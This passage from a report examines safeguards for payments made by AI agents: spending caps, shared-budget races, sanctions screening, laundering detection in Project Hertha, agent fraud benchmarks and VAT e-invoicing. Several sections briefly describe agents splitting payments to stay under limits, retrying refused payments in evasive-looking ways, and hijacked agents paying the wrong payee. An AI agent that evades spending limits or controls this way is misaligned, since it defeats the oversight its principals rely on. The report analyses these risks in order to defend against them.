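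Because the wrapper is separate, an agent that controls the coins directly could transfer them without using it, unless its wallet or the coin prevents this. Some token standards, such as ERC-3643, build the checks into the coin's transfer code.

### What a spending cap did in one experiment

Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, measured the effect of a gate on simulated purchases. Their test program bought data from a web service for $10 a time, through an imitation of UPI, India's instant payment system. With the spending policy switched on, the gate refused any payment above $10 and any that would take the day's spending above $100. Total spending fell by 27.3%, from $550 to $400, and the reported success rate was 52.8%. The results for each scenario explain both figures:

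| Scenario | Spending without policy | Spending with policy | Success with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| Overspending | $150 | $100 | 66.7% |
| Replayed token | $100 | $100 | 0% |
| Invalid token | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Token expiry | $50 | $50 | 100% |
| Repeated payment request | $50 | $50 | 100% |

The $100 cap produced the whole saving of $150, and $100 of that came from normal use. The gate refused those normal requests only because they came after the tenth. If the researchers had sent ten normal requests per run instead of 20, that part of the saving would have been zero. The 27.3% saving confirms that the cap worked, but its size depends on how many requests the researchers chose to send. It doesn't measure whether the gate can distinguish a wasteful purchase from a useful one.

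The 52.8% is the plain average of the six success rates. Uddin and colleagues call it the success rate for legitimate requests, but it includes two attacks the system was supposed to stop. Without those, 60 of 90 requests (67%) succeeded. The gate blocked all 20 replayed tokens and all 20 invalid ones, as did the version without a spending policy, because a separate token check blocks them. The token-expiry test never used an expired token, because it waited only two seconds and the tokens were valid for five minutes.

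The researchers ran everything on one computer with a single database. They acknowledge that this doesn't reproduce a distributed system, where several gates may handle payments for the same account at the same time.

### Two payments and one remaining budget

By late March, the Lyon firm has spent €8,000 of its €12,000. Suppose one copy of the agent requests the third instalment while another orders €4,000 of spare parts from Milan under the same mandate. The gate reads the total spent, finds €4,000 left and approves the first request. Before recording that payment, it reads the total again for the second request, finds the same €4,000 and approves that too. The firm has now spent €16,000, although each payment was within the remaining budget when the gate checked it.

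*Global Coherence* (2026) proves in general that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. With a budget of 10, two agents could each make a valid payment of 6 and together overspend by 2. The paper gives two remedies. One is a single ledger that checks the combined total when each payment commits. The other is to divide the budget into separate quotas, which is safe but wasteful because one agent can't use what another has left over.

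In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) found this race in 11 entries of a catalogue of budget problems in agent software. The catalogue covers the cost of running AI models, not purchases, but the arithmetic is the same. In Khan's experiment, agents that shared an unprotected counter overspent in all 30 runs. They never overspent when a lock let only one agent use the counter at a time.

A gate can get the same protection by reserving money as part of the check. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes a preflight check, which rejects a request that doesn't fit the budget but sets no money aside, from a reservation, which sets aside the maximum amount until the outcome is known. AESP checks the budget and reserves the amount without processing any other request in between. In Lyon, the first request would reserve the last €4,000 and the second would fail.

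Reservations cause a problem of their own when a reply goes missing. Suppose the gate sends the third instalment to the bank and gets no answer. After a minute it assumes that the payment failed and returns €4,000 to the budget, which the agent spends on spare parts. Then the bank completes the original payment. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prevent this by never releasing money just because time has passed. Their ledger always satisfies:

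issued = available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited

Money in transit is on its way to another agent's budget. Reserved money is set aside for a payment that the gate has not yet sent. It moves to quarantine when the payment goes out, and stays there while the outcome is unknown. Committed money is spent. While the Lyon firm waits for its bank, the line reads:

€12,000 = 0 + 0 + 0 + €4,000 + €8,000 + 0

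The €4,000 leaves quarantine if the bank proves either that it made the payment or that it didn't and no longer can. If nobody can ever find out whether the payment was made, the firm may write off that part of the budget, which leaves the agent with less to spend even if the cash is still in the account. While the outcome is unknown, the gate can safely repeat the request if it uses the same reference number and the bank ignores duplicates.

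Zhu and Wang proved that spending stays within the budget even when there are crashes, repeated messages or late payments. The proof assumes that every payment passes through the gate and that the bank's confirmations are reliable. They also tested the method by deliberately crashing two programs, but did not test it in a live payment system.

### Facts and lists that change after the check

A correct check can also become outdated before the money moves. For example, an agent may confirm a supplier's account number in the morning, and an attacker may replace it on the supplier's website before the agent pays in the afternoon. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces 66 realistic tasks for studying such gaps between checking a fact and using it. Together, rewriting prompts, monitoring the facts for changes, and merging the check and the action into one step reduced vulnerable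 runs from 12% to 8%.

The hash in step 5 of the Lyon payment closes part of this gap, because the bank can confirm that the instruction it received is the one the gate approved. But the hash doesn't help if a government adds the supplier to a sanctions list at noon, after the gate approves the payment. For R2, the best protection is to check again just before settlement and to let approvals expire within minutes.

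Checking a payment is harder if the checks run long before it goes through. In *Project Mandala*, a trial by the Bank for International Settlements and several central banks, software completes the compliance checks before anyone sends a payment instruction, then produces a cryptographic proof of compliance that travels with the money. The trial used cases such as a loan from Singapore to Malaysia. A second phase, announced in November 2025, is meant to measure the benefits. Checking early can save time at each bank along the way, but the proof covers only what was true when the checks ran.

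An outdated sanctions list is more dangerous than a missing one. If the gate has no list, R2 is undecidable and somebody will notice. If it has last week's list, R2 returns "complies" for a company that a government added yesterday. The firm can set a maximum age for the list, after which the gate treats R2 as undecidable. For price checks, FINRA describes it as good practice for a broker to use another figure, such as the previous day's closing price, when the usual one is unavailable. This works because yesterday's price is normally close to today's. An old sanctions list can't be used in the same way, because it lacks the companies added since it was issued.

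### When the checker is offline

If the gate can't run a check, the firm has to choose between blocking the payment, which engineers call failing closed, and allowing it, which they call failing open. It faces the same choice with any undecidable rule. Failing closed can stop the workshop over a €40 courier bill, while failing open gives an attacker a reason to take the checker offline.

The choice can differ by rule. R2 should normally fail closed, because the firm may be unable to recover money from a sanctioned supplier and could face a penalty for sending it. For R3, the firm already accepts that some facts arrive only after delivery, so a short outage of the VAT-number service may not justify delaying an instalment, as long as the gate queues the check for later.

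Zhu and Wang prove that when the connection between two gates breaks, they can't both keep drawing on the same unallocated money without risking overspending. But each gate can safely keep approving payments from a share of the budget reserved for it. The Lyon firm could reserve €1,000 for a gate at the workshop, which could then approve courier bills during an outage. The main gate would have €1,000 less to spend at all times, and the workshop's gate would still need some way to screen payees.

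### Wrongful blocks

Even when the gate works as designed, it sometimes blocks a payment it should have allowed. The Milan supplier may share its name with a sanctioned company, or the manager may have agreed to a higher price by phone. AESP sends the blocked payment to the principal's phone for approval, and the request expires after 30 minutes by default. If the manager is on a flight, a lawful payment fails because nobody reviewed it in time.

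More alerts can make reviews worse. Wang warns that someone who faces 50 requests in half an hour may start approving them without reading them, and AESP doesn't yet limit the number. FINRA describes a more careful process for "soft blocks", in which a broker's staff can lift a block if they follow written steps and record why they released the order. A supervisor then separately reviews their reasons. A small firm could copy this by having a second person review each month's overrides.

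The supplier has much less recourse than the buyer. AESP sends every review to the principal, and in See and Tan's demonstration the buyer supplies missing evidence. Neither design lets the supplier contest a refusal, although the supplier goes unpaid. If a payment is refused because of a mistaken match on a sanctions list, the Milan firm needs to learn the reason, reach a person who can overrule the gate, and have the correction stored so that the third instalment doesn't fail for the same reason as the second.

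## Watching payment networks for suspicious patterns

The Lyon firm's gate has data on little beyond the firm's own orders. If the Milan supplier were a front for a criminal group and passed each €4,000 on to a dozen new accounts within the hour, every instalment could still satisfy R1 to R4. Only the banks that hold those accounts, or the operator of the network that connects them, could notice the onward transfers.

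### Screening names and monitoring accounts

For sanctions screening, a bank's software scores how closely each party's name and address match the entries on a sanctions list. It has to catch near matches because many names have several spellings and a sanctioned company can change a letter in its name. Suppose the supplier's name is Orsi Meccanica and the list contains an Orsi Mekanik in another country. If the score needed to stop a payment is low, the software stops the payment to Milan, but if it is high, the software may let through a sanctioned company that has slightly altered its name.

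An analyst can usually settle the matter by comparing addresses and registration numbers, if the payment message includes them. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Keystone* explains that the newer ISO 20022 format puts street, town and postcode in separate fields, which makes addresses less ambiguous for screening software. A message can also carry a code unique to each company, so identifying Orsi Meccanica no longer depends on how its name is spelled.

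Money laundering means hiding where illegally obtained money came from, often by moving it through a chain of accounts. No list of names reveals it, so banks monitor what accounts do:

1. The bank collects an account's transactions and what it knows about the customer, such as the line of business.
2. Fixed rules or a statistical model score the activity.
3. A score above a threshold triggers an alert.
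4. An analyst examines the alert and may ask the customer for an explanation, such as the invoice behind a transfer.
5. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank reports it to the country's financial intelligence unit, the agency that receives such reports.

*Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a research review, identifies false positives as the key difficulty in monitoring payments for suspicious patterns. It also describes replacing fixed rules with machine learning as more an aspiration than a reality. Some developers want to automate analysts' work as well. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025) presents a prototype in which AI agents handle every step from accepting a new customer to investigating alerts and reporting.

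### Ten seconds for an instant payment

An analyst may need an hour to tell two companies apart, which is too long for an instant payment. The European Union's 2024 instant payments regulation requires the payee's bank to make the money available within 10 seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If no confirmation arrives in that time, the payer's bank must restore the payer's account to its state before the payment.

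According to the regulation's preamble, screening both parties to every transfer produced a very high number of alerts, the large majority of them false. Banks couldn't verify the alerts in time, so they rejected the payments.

The EU responded by having banks check customers instead of individual instant transfers. Since 9 January 2025, banks that offer instant transfers must screen their own customers at least once every calendar day, and immediately after any new or amended EU asset freeze. While an instant transfer is under way, neither bank may screen the payer or the payee against EU asset freezes. If the Lyon agent pays by instant transfer, R2 therefore depends mostly on how well the bank in Milan has screened its own customer.

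The ban on repeat checks applies only to checks for EU asset freezes and bans on making funds available to listed parties. A bank may still check other lists, such as American ones, and must still comply with money-laundering law. The ban also binds only payment providers, so the Lyon firm's own gate can look up the supplier seconds before the firm pays, which is a good reason to keep R2 in the gate.

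The law firm HFW considers that daily screening should, in theory, fully make up for the missing check on each transfer. In practice, if the Milan bank overlooks a match, the Lyon bank no longer does a second check. To make banks careful, the regulation requires member states to set maximum fines of at least 10% of a bank's annual turnover. Banks must also report what share of payments they reject because of sanctions, and the European Commission must evaluate the rule by October 2028.

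The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, took a looser approach in its September 2022 guidance, which lets each bank decide whether and how to screen instant payments based on its own risk assessment. OFAC considers purely domestic payments less risky because US banks already screen their own customers, reasoning that the EU later turned into a rule. It encourages payment systems to let banks remove doubtful payments from automatic processing and investigate them. It also says that the speed of instant payments should not discourage banks from applying controls.

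OFAC also treats a payment as less risky if it fits past behaviour that the bank has vetted. A much larger payment than usual, or one to a foreign payee the customer has never dealt with, carries more risk. An agent that compares suppliers across Europe every week would regularly make the riskier kind of payment as part of its normal work.

Neither approach gives an analyst time to investigate money laundering before an ordinary instant payment settles. A model can score the payment within seconds, but a person will usually see the alert after the money has arrived, and perhaps after it has left the receiving account.

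### Project Hertha

A single bank also sees only part of a laundering scheme. If one account sends money to 30 others at eight banks, most of those banks see a few unremarkable deposits. The operator of the payment system sees all 30 transfers, though it knows much less than the banks about the people behind them. *Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, measured how much the operator's view could add to the banks' own.

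The researchers generated a year of synthetic data covering 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks and 308 million transactions. They planted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, including "fan-in", where many accounts pay one, and "fan-out", where one account pays many. In the data used to train the models, 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were illicit. Banks had all the data on their own customers. To protect privacy, the payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the two accounts.

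Models trained on seven of the ten types over the first nine months, then looked for illicit accounts in the last three months. The other three types tested how well the models could spot types they hadn't trained on. For a fair comparison, every model flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest.

| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Together | Gain over banks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
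| Known types | 52% | 48% | 57% | 9% |
| New types | 33% | 31% | 41% | 26% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% | 12% |

The last column shows relative gains, which Hertha's researchers calculated from unrounded figures. In absolute terms, working together raised detection by about five percentage points overall and eight on new types. The researchers call the improvement material but small.

Each bank's model received the payment system's risk score as an additional input and learned when to rely on it. Replacing the bank's own score with the payment system's made detection worse. The additional score helped most with schemes that spread over many accounts in the same network, and much less with schemes that involved few accounts or moved some of the money in cash, which the payment system doesn't record.

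These figures also imply many wrong flags. If 1% of the test accounts were illicit, as in the training data, then a model that flagged 1% of accounts and found 44% of the illicit ones was wrong about roughly 56% of its flags. Changing the threshold can change this share. In the payment system, 5% of flags were wrong when it flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, but 73% were wrong when it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones.

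Hertha's 44% counts accounts found in a simulation, so comparing it with Europol's estimate that countries recover less than 2% of laundered money doesn't show how much better the models are than today's banks. The planted schemes came from published reports and expert advice, so the models were tested only on kinds of crime that experts already know how to describe. The simulation covered low-value payments in one country, modelled on the United Kingdom, and left out sanctions lists, company ownership records and business accounts. It therefore doesn't cover the payment from Lyon to Milan, which is between two companies in different countries.

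An earlier BIS project, Aurora, reported much larger gains from having institutions analyse transactions jointly, within a country and across borders. According to the Hertha report, Aurora showed that detection accuracy could triple while false positives fell by 80%. *Working together to ensure financial integrity* (Skingsley, 2025) describes techniques for this joint analysis that let banks and authorities share intelligence without revealing private customer data.

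Part of the difference comes from the baselines. Aurora measured its improvement against banks that work separately and use fixed rules, while the banks working alone in Hertha already had the same kind of machine-learning model as the payment system. A bank that still relies on rules might therefore gain a lot from a better model before it shares any information.

### A million payments and 10,392 alerts

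Even an excellent test produces mostly wrong alerts when the thing it looks for is rare. Take a million payments, of which 0.04% are illicit, as in Hertha. Suppose a test catches 99% of illicit payments and wrongly flags only 1% of lawful ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 396 | 4 | 400 |
| Lawful | 9,996 | 989,604 | 999,600 |
| Total | 10,392 | 989,608 | 1,000,000 |

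Only 396 of the 10,392 alerts are right, which is a precision of 3.8%. An analyst who opens an alert at random will find a lawful payment 96 times out of 100. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and illicit share p:

precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Catching all 400 illicit payments would raise precision by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to 28%. For half of the alerts to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.04%, or one lawful payment in 2,500.

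Judging accounts instead of payments can also improve precision. In Hertha, 1% of accounts were illicit, which is 25 times the share for payments. Among a million accounts, a test that catches 99% of illicit accounts and wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones would flag 9,900 of each, so half of its alerts would be right. An account also provides more evidence than a single payment. But that evidence takes time to build up, and an instant payment has to go through or fail within 10 seconds.

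The term "false-positive rate" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. In the calculation above, it means the share of lawful payments that the test flags, which is 1%. The Hertha report mostly uses it for the share of flags that are wrong, which is 96% in the same example. When the report says that bank alert systems may have false-positive rates as high as 95%, it means that as many as 95% of their flags may be wrong, not that the banks stop 95% of lawful payments.

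### When agents do the paying

Fraud systems at shops and payment companies rely heavily on signs that a person is present. Stripe lists browser fingerprints, mouse movements, battery level and window size among the signals that "vanish" when an agent places the order, according to sysdesign-wiki's *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce* (2026), a summary of a Stripe post. Riskified's *Agentic commerce means detecting fraud with less data* warns that losing these signals may significantly reduce the accuracy of fraud models. Both companies sell fraud detection, and both recommend checking the customer's history across a large network of shops instead.

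The missing signals also make honest agents look suspicious. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) points out that bot detection has long assumed that a visitor is either a human or a bot. Shops could once block bots without losing sales, but now some of the visitors that fail the test for being human are agents shopping for customers.

Software can learn to recognise agents as a third group, at least for now. In *FP-Agent*, Ethan Wang (2026) recorded seven browsing agents and people as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from people and from one another. A detector built on these differences recognised all seven agents, whereas the bot detection of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, recognised one.

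Distinguishing agents from simpler bots is harder. In *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), people, bots and agents shopped on a test website, and some of the bots posed as people or agents. People's visits varied most, bots' visits were generally more repetitive, and agents' visits often fell in between. Of the four classifiers, one mislabelled 47 bot visits as agent visits, another mislabelled 46, and a third mislabelled seven agent visits as bot visits.

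Stripe introduced a score in May 2026 that estimates whether a payment comes from a malicious bot or from an agent with a real buyer, as sysdesign-wiki's *Agentic-commerce bot score* describes. Mistaking either for the other matters to a shop, but identifying an agent correctly doesn't rule out fraud, because the agent can still be working for a thief. Stripe's *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026* says that the company's payment tokens for agents can carry risk signals, such as the likelihood that a card is stolen.

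To detect money laundering, a bank relies on a customer's payment habits much more than on mouse movements. If the Lyon firm hands its purchasing to an agent, its last five years of payments stop being a good guide to what is normal. The bank could keep a separate history for the agent if the agent has a stable identity. That history would start empty, as it does for every new customer, so the bank can't treat a lack of history as suspicious.

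Agents may also act alike in ways that people don't. Suppose 2,000 workshops use the same purchasing agent, and its maker updates the underlying model overnight. The next morning, the agents all conclude that the Milan supplier offers the best price. The supplier's account, which normally receives ten payments a day, receives 2,000, many from new customers. A monitoring model could flag this as a fan-in scheme.

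Hertha's simulated customers were people, so its results don't show how often this would happen. A 1% false positive rate among people means a small, steady number of alerts about unrelated accounts, whereas among copies of one agent, the same average could come from 99 days without alerts and one day on which every customer of that agent triggers one.

The shortage of confirmed cases may be the hardest of these problems to solve. Hertha compared models that learned from past cases with models that had none and looked for anything unusual. The first group found 39% of illicit accounts, and the second found 6%. Between 92% and 95% of the second group's flags were wrong, because rare behaviour is usually innocent. Learning from past cases also helped with new types of scheme, where the first group found 31% of accounts and the second found 5%.

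Banks have little such experience with agents. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* notes that the British department store John Lewis attributes 2.5% of searches to AI agents, up from 0.3% a year earlier. Not every search leads to a purchase, and only a small fraction of purchases are investigated and confirmed as fraud. Until more cases accumulate, banks have to rely on simulations or on what they learned from payments made by people.

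### Fraud models tested on simulated agents

Ogunsusi (2026), who works on fraud risk at American Express, used the second approach in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*. Ogunsusi added simulated agents to a synthetic set of payments, each with an identity, a spending limit and a permitted range of purchases, and measured model performance by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 100% for a perfect model.

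The model scored 52% with only the basic facts of each transaction. Adding the customer's past behaviour raised this to 67%, and adding facts about the agent raised it to 69%. Most of the improvement came from history, which a bank lacks when an agent is new.

The whole system combined the model with checks on the agent's identity and limits. It caught nearly all simulated cases of impersonation and every purchase outside an agent's permitted range, but only 72% of hijacked agents. That gap is plausible because a purchase outside the permitted range contradicts a recorded field, while a hijacked agent has a valid identity and can stay within its limits. Ogunsusi says the system still needs validation on real agent transactions.

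Srivastava and Paul (2026), of Gordon AI, built a harder test in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, using synthetic traffic based on data from real agent payments over x402. The test has 20 kinds of fraud, and in six of them the seller is who it claims to be but takes more than it should. The limits vary with each agent's usual spending, so no fixed amount separates fraud from normal use. Even among lawful purchases, 14.6% cost over 15% more than the quoted price.

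They set their detectors to flag at most 10% of lawful sessions, and the actual rate on the test data was 6.5%. Some results bear directly on the Lyon order:

| Simulated case | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Agent pays more than its limit | 90% |
| Agent splits a payment to stay under its limit | 53% |
| Somebody substitutes another payee | 6% |
| Genuine seller overcharges by 15–70% | 3% |
| Lawful session | 6.5% |

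For eight of the 20 kinds, including the last two frauds in the table, the detectors did no better than chance. An agent whose payments had gone to a stranger was about as likely to trigger an alert as one that had done nothing wrong. The detectors did better on splitting, but a detector that misses almost half of such cases can't replace a gate that has access to the order's total.

The figure for each kind of fraud is based on about 30 sessions and could be off by 19 percentage points. The underlying payments came from only six agents, one of which made 81.6% of them. The median payment was $0.007, so a human review, assumed to cost $1, would cost 143 times as much as the typical payment. A bank that handles €4,000 instalments can afford to look more closely. The low score for overcharging may also depend on the payment method. Srivastava and Paul expect that detectors could compare the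 charge with the quote on a checkout system that links the two, as the hash in an AP2 mandate does.

Srivastava and Paul calculated that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of lawful traffic, would together flag 47% of it for review. They therefore set one threshold for the combined score.

### Lawful customers caught by mistake

The 9,996 payments wrongly flagged in the base-rate calculation are all lawful. If the Lyon firm's bank rejects the second instalment, the supplier may hold back the parts and the workshop may have to stop. Merchants cause similar harm when they decline good orders. Visa reports that 65% of merchants have false-positive, or "customer insult", rates between 2% and 10%, which is at least twice the rate in the base-rate calculation.

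When a mistaken alert leads to a refused payment, the agent can make the problem worse. It may try a smaller amount or another account, which looks like an effort to avoid detection. It may also pay twice. In Srivastava and Paul's simulated traffic, 20.3% of settlements failed and the agents retried 70% of those. In 65% of the retries, the agent didn't reuse the original payment's reference, which would have marked the retry as a repeat, so the buyer paid again.

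Customers also find it hard to answer a suspicion that nobody can explain. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) contrasts fixed rules, which flag a transaction because it matches a known warning sign, with AI tools that continuously revise their risk estimates. Under a rule, the Lyon firm could at least learn that a first payment to a new foreign supplier had triggered the alert, and send the order and the invoice. If its risk score had instead crept up over three months, the firm would have nothing specific to rebut. The Hertha researchers suggest that payment systems should pass on the reasons for a flag, such as an unusual amount or counterparty. That would help the bank's analysts, but laws against "tipping off" restrict what the bank can reveal about a report to the authorities, so it may have to withhold some of the reasons from the customer.

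Some banks prefer to keep agents out altogether. In September 2026, six large banks warned that shopping agents could create new fraud and privacy risks (Ofonagoro, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*, 2026). A month later, Royal Bank of Canada decided to block other companies' personal agents from its online banking (PYMNTS, *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks*, 2026). This protects customers from hijacked agents, but it also blocks agents that work properly, so the bank will learn little about how those agents behave in its accounts. Daly's *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (2026) describes pilots by Visa, J.P. Morgan's Kinexys and others that instead test controls on agents' identity. Such controls could let a bank stop one agent without stopping them all.

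A wrong flag can also damage later decisions. In Hertha's design, banks tell the payment system the outcome for each flagged account, and the model retrains on those outcomes. Suppose the Lyon firm's bank closes the account because an alert was never resolved, and the payment system counts the closure as a confirmed crime. The model then learns to treat an innocent customer's payments as criminal, and other workshops that use the same agent will score higher too. To prevent this, the bank has to report "closed without a finding" separately from "confirmed", and correct the record if the firm later clears its name.

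## Reporting each sale to the tax authority

Banks have records of payments but usually not of the orders behind them. A growing number of tax authorities collect data on the sale rather than the payment, mainly to enforce VAT. The data comes from each invoice and includes the parties, the goods and the price.

Each business charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid on its purchases, and sends the difference to the state. Suppose the Lyon workshop buys €10,000 of steel from a French supplier and pays 20% VAT, or €2,000. It then sells a machine to a French customer for €15,000 plus €3,000 VAT, so it owes the tax authority €1,000. The workshop's evidence for the €2,000 is the supplier's invoice. A false invoice for another €5,000 of steel would reduce its VAT bill to zero.

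The Lyon firm itself declares €2,400 of French VAT on the €12,000 of parts from Milan and normally deducts the same amount in the same return, so it pays no VAT on them. The Italian tax authority still needs to know that the supplier was right to charge no VAT, and the French authority needs to know that the parts have entered the French VAT system.

### Clearance and reporting

In a clearance system, an invoice isn't valid until the tax authority's software has accepted it. Clearance is common in Latin America, and Italy has required it for almost all sales between Italian residents since January 2019. The seller uploads the invoice to a state platform, the Sistema di Interscambio. If the file passes the platform's checks, the platform delivers it to the buyer and sends the seller a receipt. A buyer can't deduct VAT using an invoice that bypassed the platform, so honest buyers have a reason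 to insist that sellers use it.

The platform can reject an invoice, but it checks only formal requirements, such as whether the necessary fields are present. The tax authority later compares the contents with VAT returns and other records. The platform also doesn't control payment, since a buyer can pay before the invoice exists.

In a reporting system, the seller sends the invoice straight to the buyer and gives the tax authority the data at the same time or soon after. Hungary started in July 2018 with domestic invoices between businesses that included at least 100,000 forints of VAT. It removed that threshold in July 2020 and added consumer and cross-border sales in January 2021, according to VATupdate. Spain gives large firms about four working days to send their data.

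When the authority's computers fail, a reporting system can accept the data late, but a clearance system has to stop sales or allow an exception. Peru, for example, lets firms issue paper invoices during an internet outage and enter them in the system afterwards.

Both countries have extended their systems since then. Italy added cross-border invoices to its platform in July 2022 and small businesses on a flat-rate tax scheme in January 2024, according to Integra International's *Italy E Invoicing*. So the Milan supplier already sends Italy's tax authority the details of its sale to Lyon. Hungary set 1 September 2026 as the date when reporting digital receipt data becomes mandatory, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on a new e-invoicing system designed to fit EU rules (Thomson Reuters' *Regulatory updates*).

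### The Milan invoice under the EU reform

France learns much less than Italy about the Milan sale. EU tax authorities exchange totals, so France can find out how much the supplier sold to the Lyon firm over a period, but not what was on each invoice. A reform called VAT in the Digital Age, which the EU adopted on 11 March 2025, will change this from 1 July 2030.

The main rules are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2025/516* (2025). Suppose the Lyon firm repeats its order in March 2031, pays on 2, 16 and 30 March, and receives the parts on the last of those days. The reporting would run as follows:

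1. The supplier issues an electronic invoice within 10 days of the delivery, so by 9 April. The invoice has to be a structured file that software can process, which rules out a plain scan.
2. The supplier sends the data to Italy's tax authority when it issues the invoice. The data include the invoice number and date, both firms' VAT numbers, the goods, the amount and the supplier's bank account.
3. Italy passes the data to a central EU database, called central VIES, within one day.
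4. The Lyon firm reports its purchase to the French tax authority within five days of receiving the invoice, and France passes that on within a day.
5. The database compares the two reports and makes the result available to the tax authorities.

If everyone uses all the time allowed, the comparison happens around 15 April, 16 days after the last instalment and 44 days after the first. For this order, the reform works as an after-the-fact audit, though it is often described as real-time reporting.

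The comparison also depends on whether France requires buyers to report. The directive lets each country exempt them, on the theory that other measures may already ensure that sellers report. If France exempts them, it will have no report from Lyon to compare with the one from Milan. By 31 March 2033, the European Commission must assess how these exemptions affect fraud in other countries.

Suppliers have a strong incentive to report. A supplier that sends no data or incorrect data loses the right to sell without charging VAT, unless it can justify the failure. At Italy's standard rate of 22%, the Milan supplier would owe €2,640 in VAT it never collected from the buyer.

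The database itself is the subject of a separate law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/517* (2025). Together, the two laws provide for some automatic checks but leave other questions open:

| Question about the order | Automatic answer from 2030? |
|---|---|
| Are both VAT numbers valid? | Yes, with the name and address behind each |
| Do the seller's and buyer's reports agree? | Yes, if the buyer's country makes buyers report |
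| Did the money go to the supplier's account? | No. The report includes the account number but no proof of payment |
| Did the parts leave Italy? | No |
| Did the parts exist, at that price? | No |

Two matching reports are good evidence that the parts left Italy, but R3 stays undecidable until somebody checks with the carrier.

Even a valid VAT number is limited evidence that a business is legitimate, because a fraudster who needs a company for only six weeks may have one the whole time. Countries may do only preliminary checks before they register a business and complete the rest up to six months later. They must treat a business as inactive, and mark its number as invalid, if it still hasn't reported any cross-border sales six months after missing a deadline, or hasn't filed VAT returns for a year. They can act sooner if they learn that a business has closed or gave false information.

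The bank account number could be the most useful field for the Lyon firm's own gate. The directive adds it so that tax authorities can trace payments as well as goods. The gate could compare this number with the account in the agent's payment instruction and stop the payment if they differ. This would catch an attacker who changed the account number on the supplier's website, but not one who also forged the invoice.

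Since April 2025, the reform has allowed EU countries to make domestic e-invoicing mandatory under certain conditions, according to Agencia Tributaria's *Practical manual VAT 2025*. Countries that already had real-time domestic reporting have until 1 January 2035 to align it with the EU rules, so Italy and Hungary can keep their own versions for some years after cross-border reporting begins.

### Effects on tax revenue

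Peru provides some of the best evidence on whether such systems raise more tax. It required firms to adopt e-invoicing in waves, so economists could compare firms that already had to use it with firms that did not yet have to. Bellon, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Digitalization to Improve Tax Compliance*, did this with tax records from about 78,000 firms. They estimated these effects for the first year:

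| Reported by firms | Change |
|---|---|
| Sales | +6.6% |
| Purchases | +4.5% |
| Value added | +5.9% |
| VAT owed | +7.2% |
| VAT actually paid | +4.5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

Firms could owe more without paying more because many had unused VAT credits from earlier years. Payments rose by more than 5% among smaller firms and hardly changed among large ones. The effects also grew over time. By the fourth quarter after the deadline, payments were about 10% higher, and reported sales, purchases and value added were up by 10–15%. (The International Growth Centre's *When enforcement goes digital* (2026) cites a later version of the study for growth of 10–15% "by year four", but in the working paper the increase took four quarters.)

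The data can't show directly whether firms produced more or only reported more. But employment barely rose, which suggests that most of the increase was output firms had previously hidden.

The study left out 7,443 firms that Peru's tax authority had placed in separate waves because they had been involved in fictitious or fraudulent transactions. These firms faced extra audits, which would have made the effect of e-invoicing harder to isolate. At most 20% of them adopted it, compared with over 80% of the others. The results therefore apply to ordinary firms that under-report some of their sales, and provide little evidence about firms created to commit fraud.

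Rwandan tax records from 2012 to 2019 support the same conclusion. *E-invoicing, tax audits and VAT compliance*, by Murasi, Karangwa and Kotsogiannis, found that e-invoicing raised firms' net VAT payments and made VAT audits more efficient. The gain in audit efficiency matters for agents too, because good records let a human auditor check more in the same time.

Before Hungary introduced invoice reporting, it required shops and restaurants to install cash registers that send sealed sales records to the tax authority, typically every 30 minutes. *Digitalization against the shadow economy* (Ván, Lovics and colleagues, 2022) estimates the effect from the different installation dates at 20,634 firms, which is stronger evidence than national totals. Small firms increased their reported turnover more than large firms did. Large firms pay most of the VAT, so tax revenue rose less than reported sales.

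Over the same period, Hungary's VAT gap fell sharply. The gap is the difference between the VAT that would be due if everyone followed the law and the VAT the state collects. Between 2012 and 2015, it fell from 22.2% to 16.5% by the European Commission's estimate, and from 24% to 13.1% by the Hungarian statistical office's. But the economy was recovering, and the government had also limited cash payments between businesses and begun to track goods on the roads. Ván and colleagues therefore argue that it's impossible to tell from the totals how much the cash registers contributed to the fall.

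The figures for Hungary's invoice reporting also can't separate its effect from that of other measures against evasion, because they compare revenue before and after it began, without a comparison group of firms that didn't have to report. Finance minister Mihály Varga said that invoice reporting had contributed to a rise of 403 billion forints (€1.3 billion) in annual VAT revenue, according to Daily News Hungary's *Online invoicing system contributes to whitening economy, says finance minister*. Portfolio's *Hungary's 'wonder weapon' brings budget billions of forints* (2019) put the gain at hundreds of billions of forints a year, because revenue had grown faster than economic conditions could explain.

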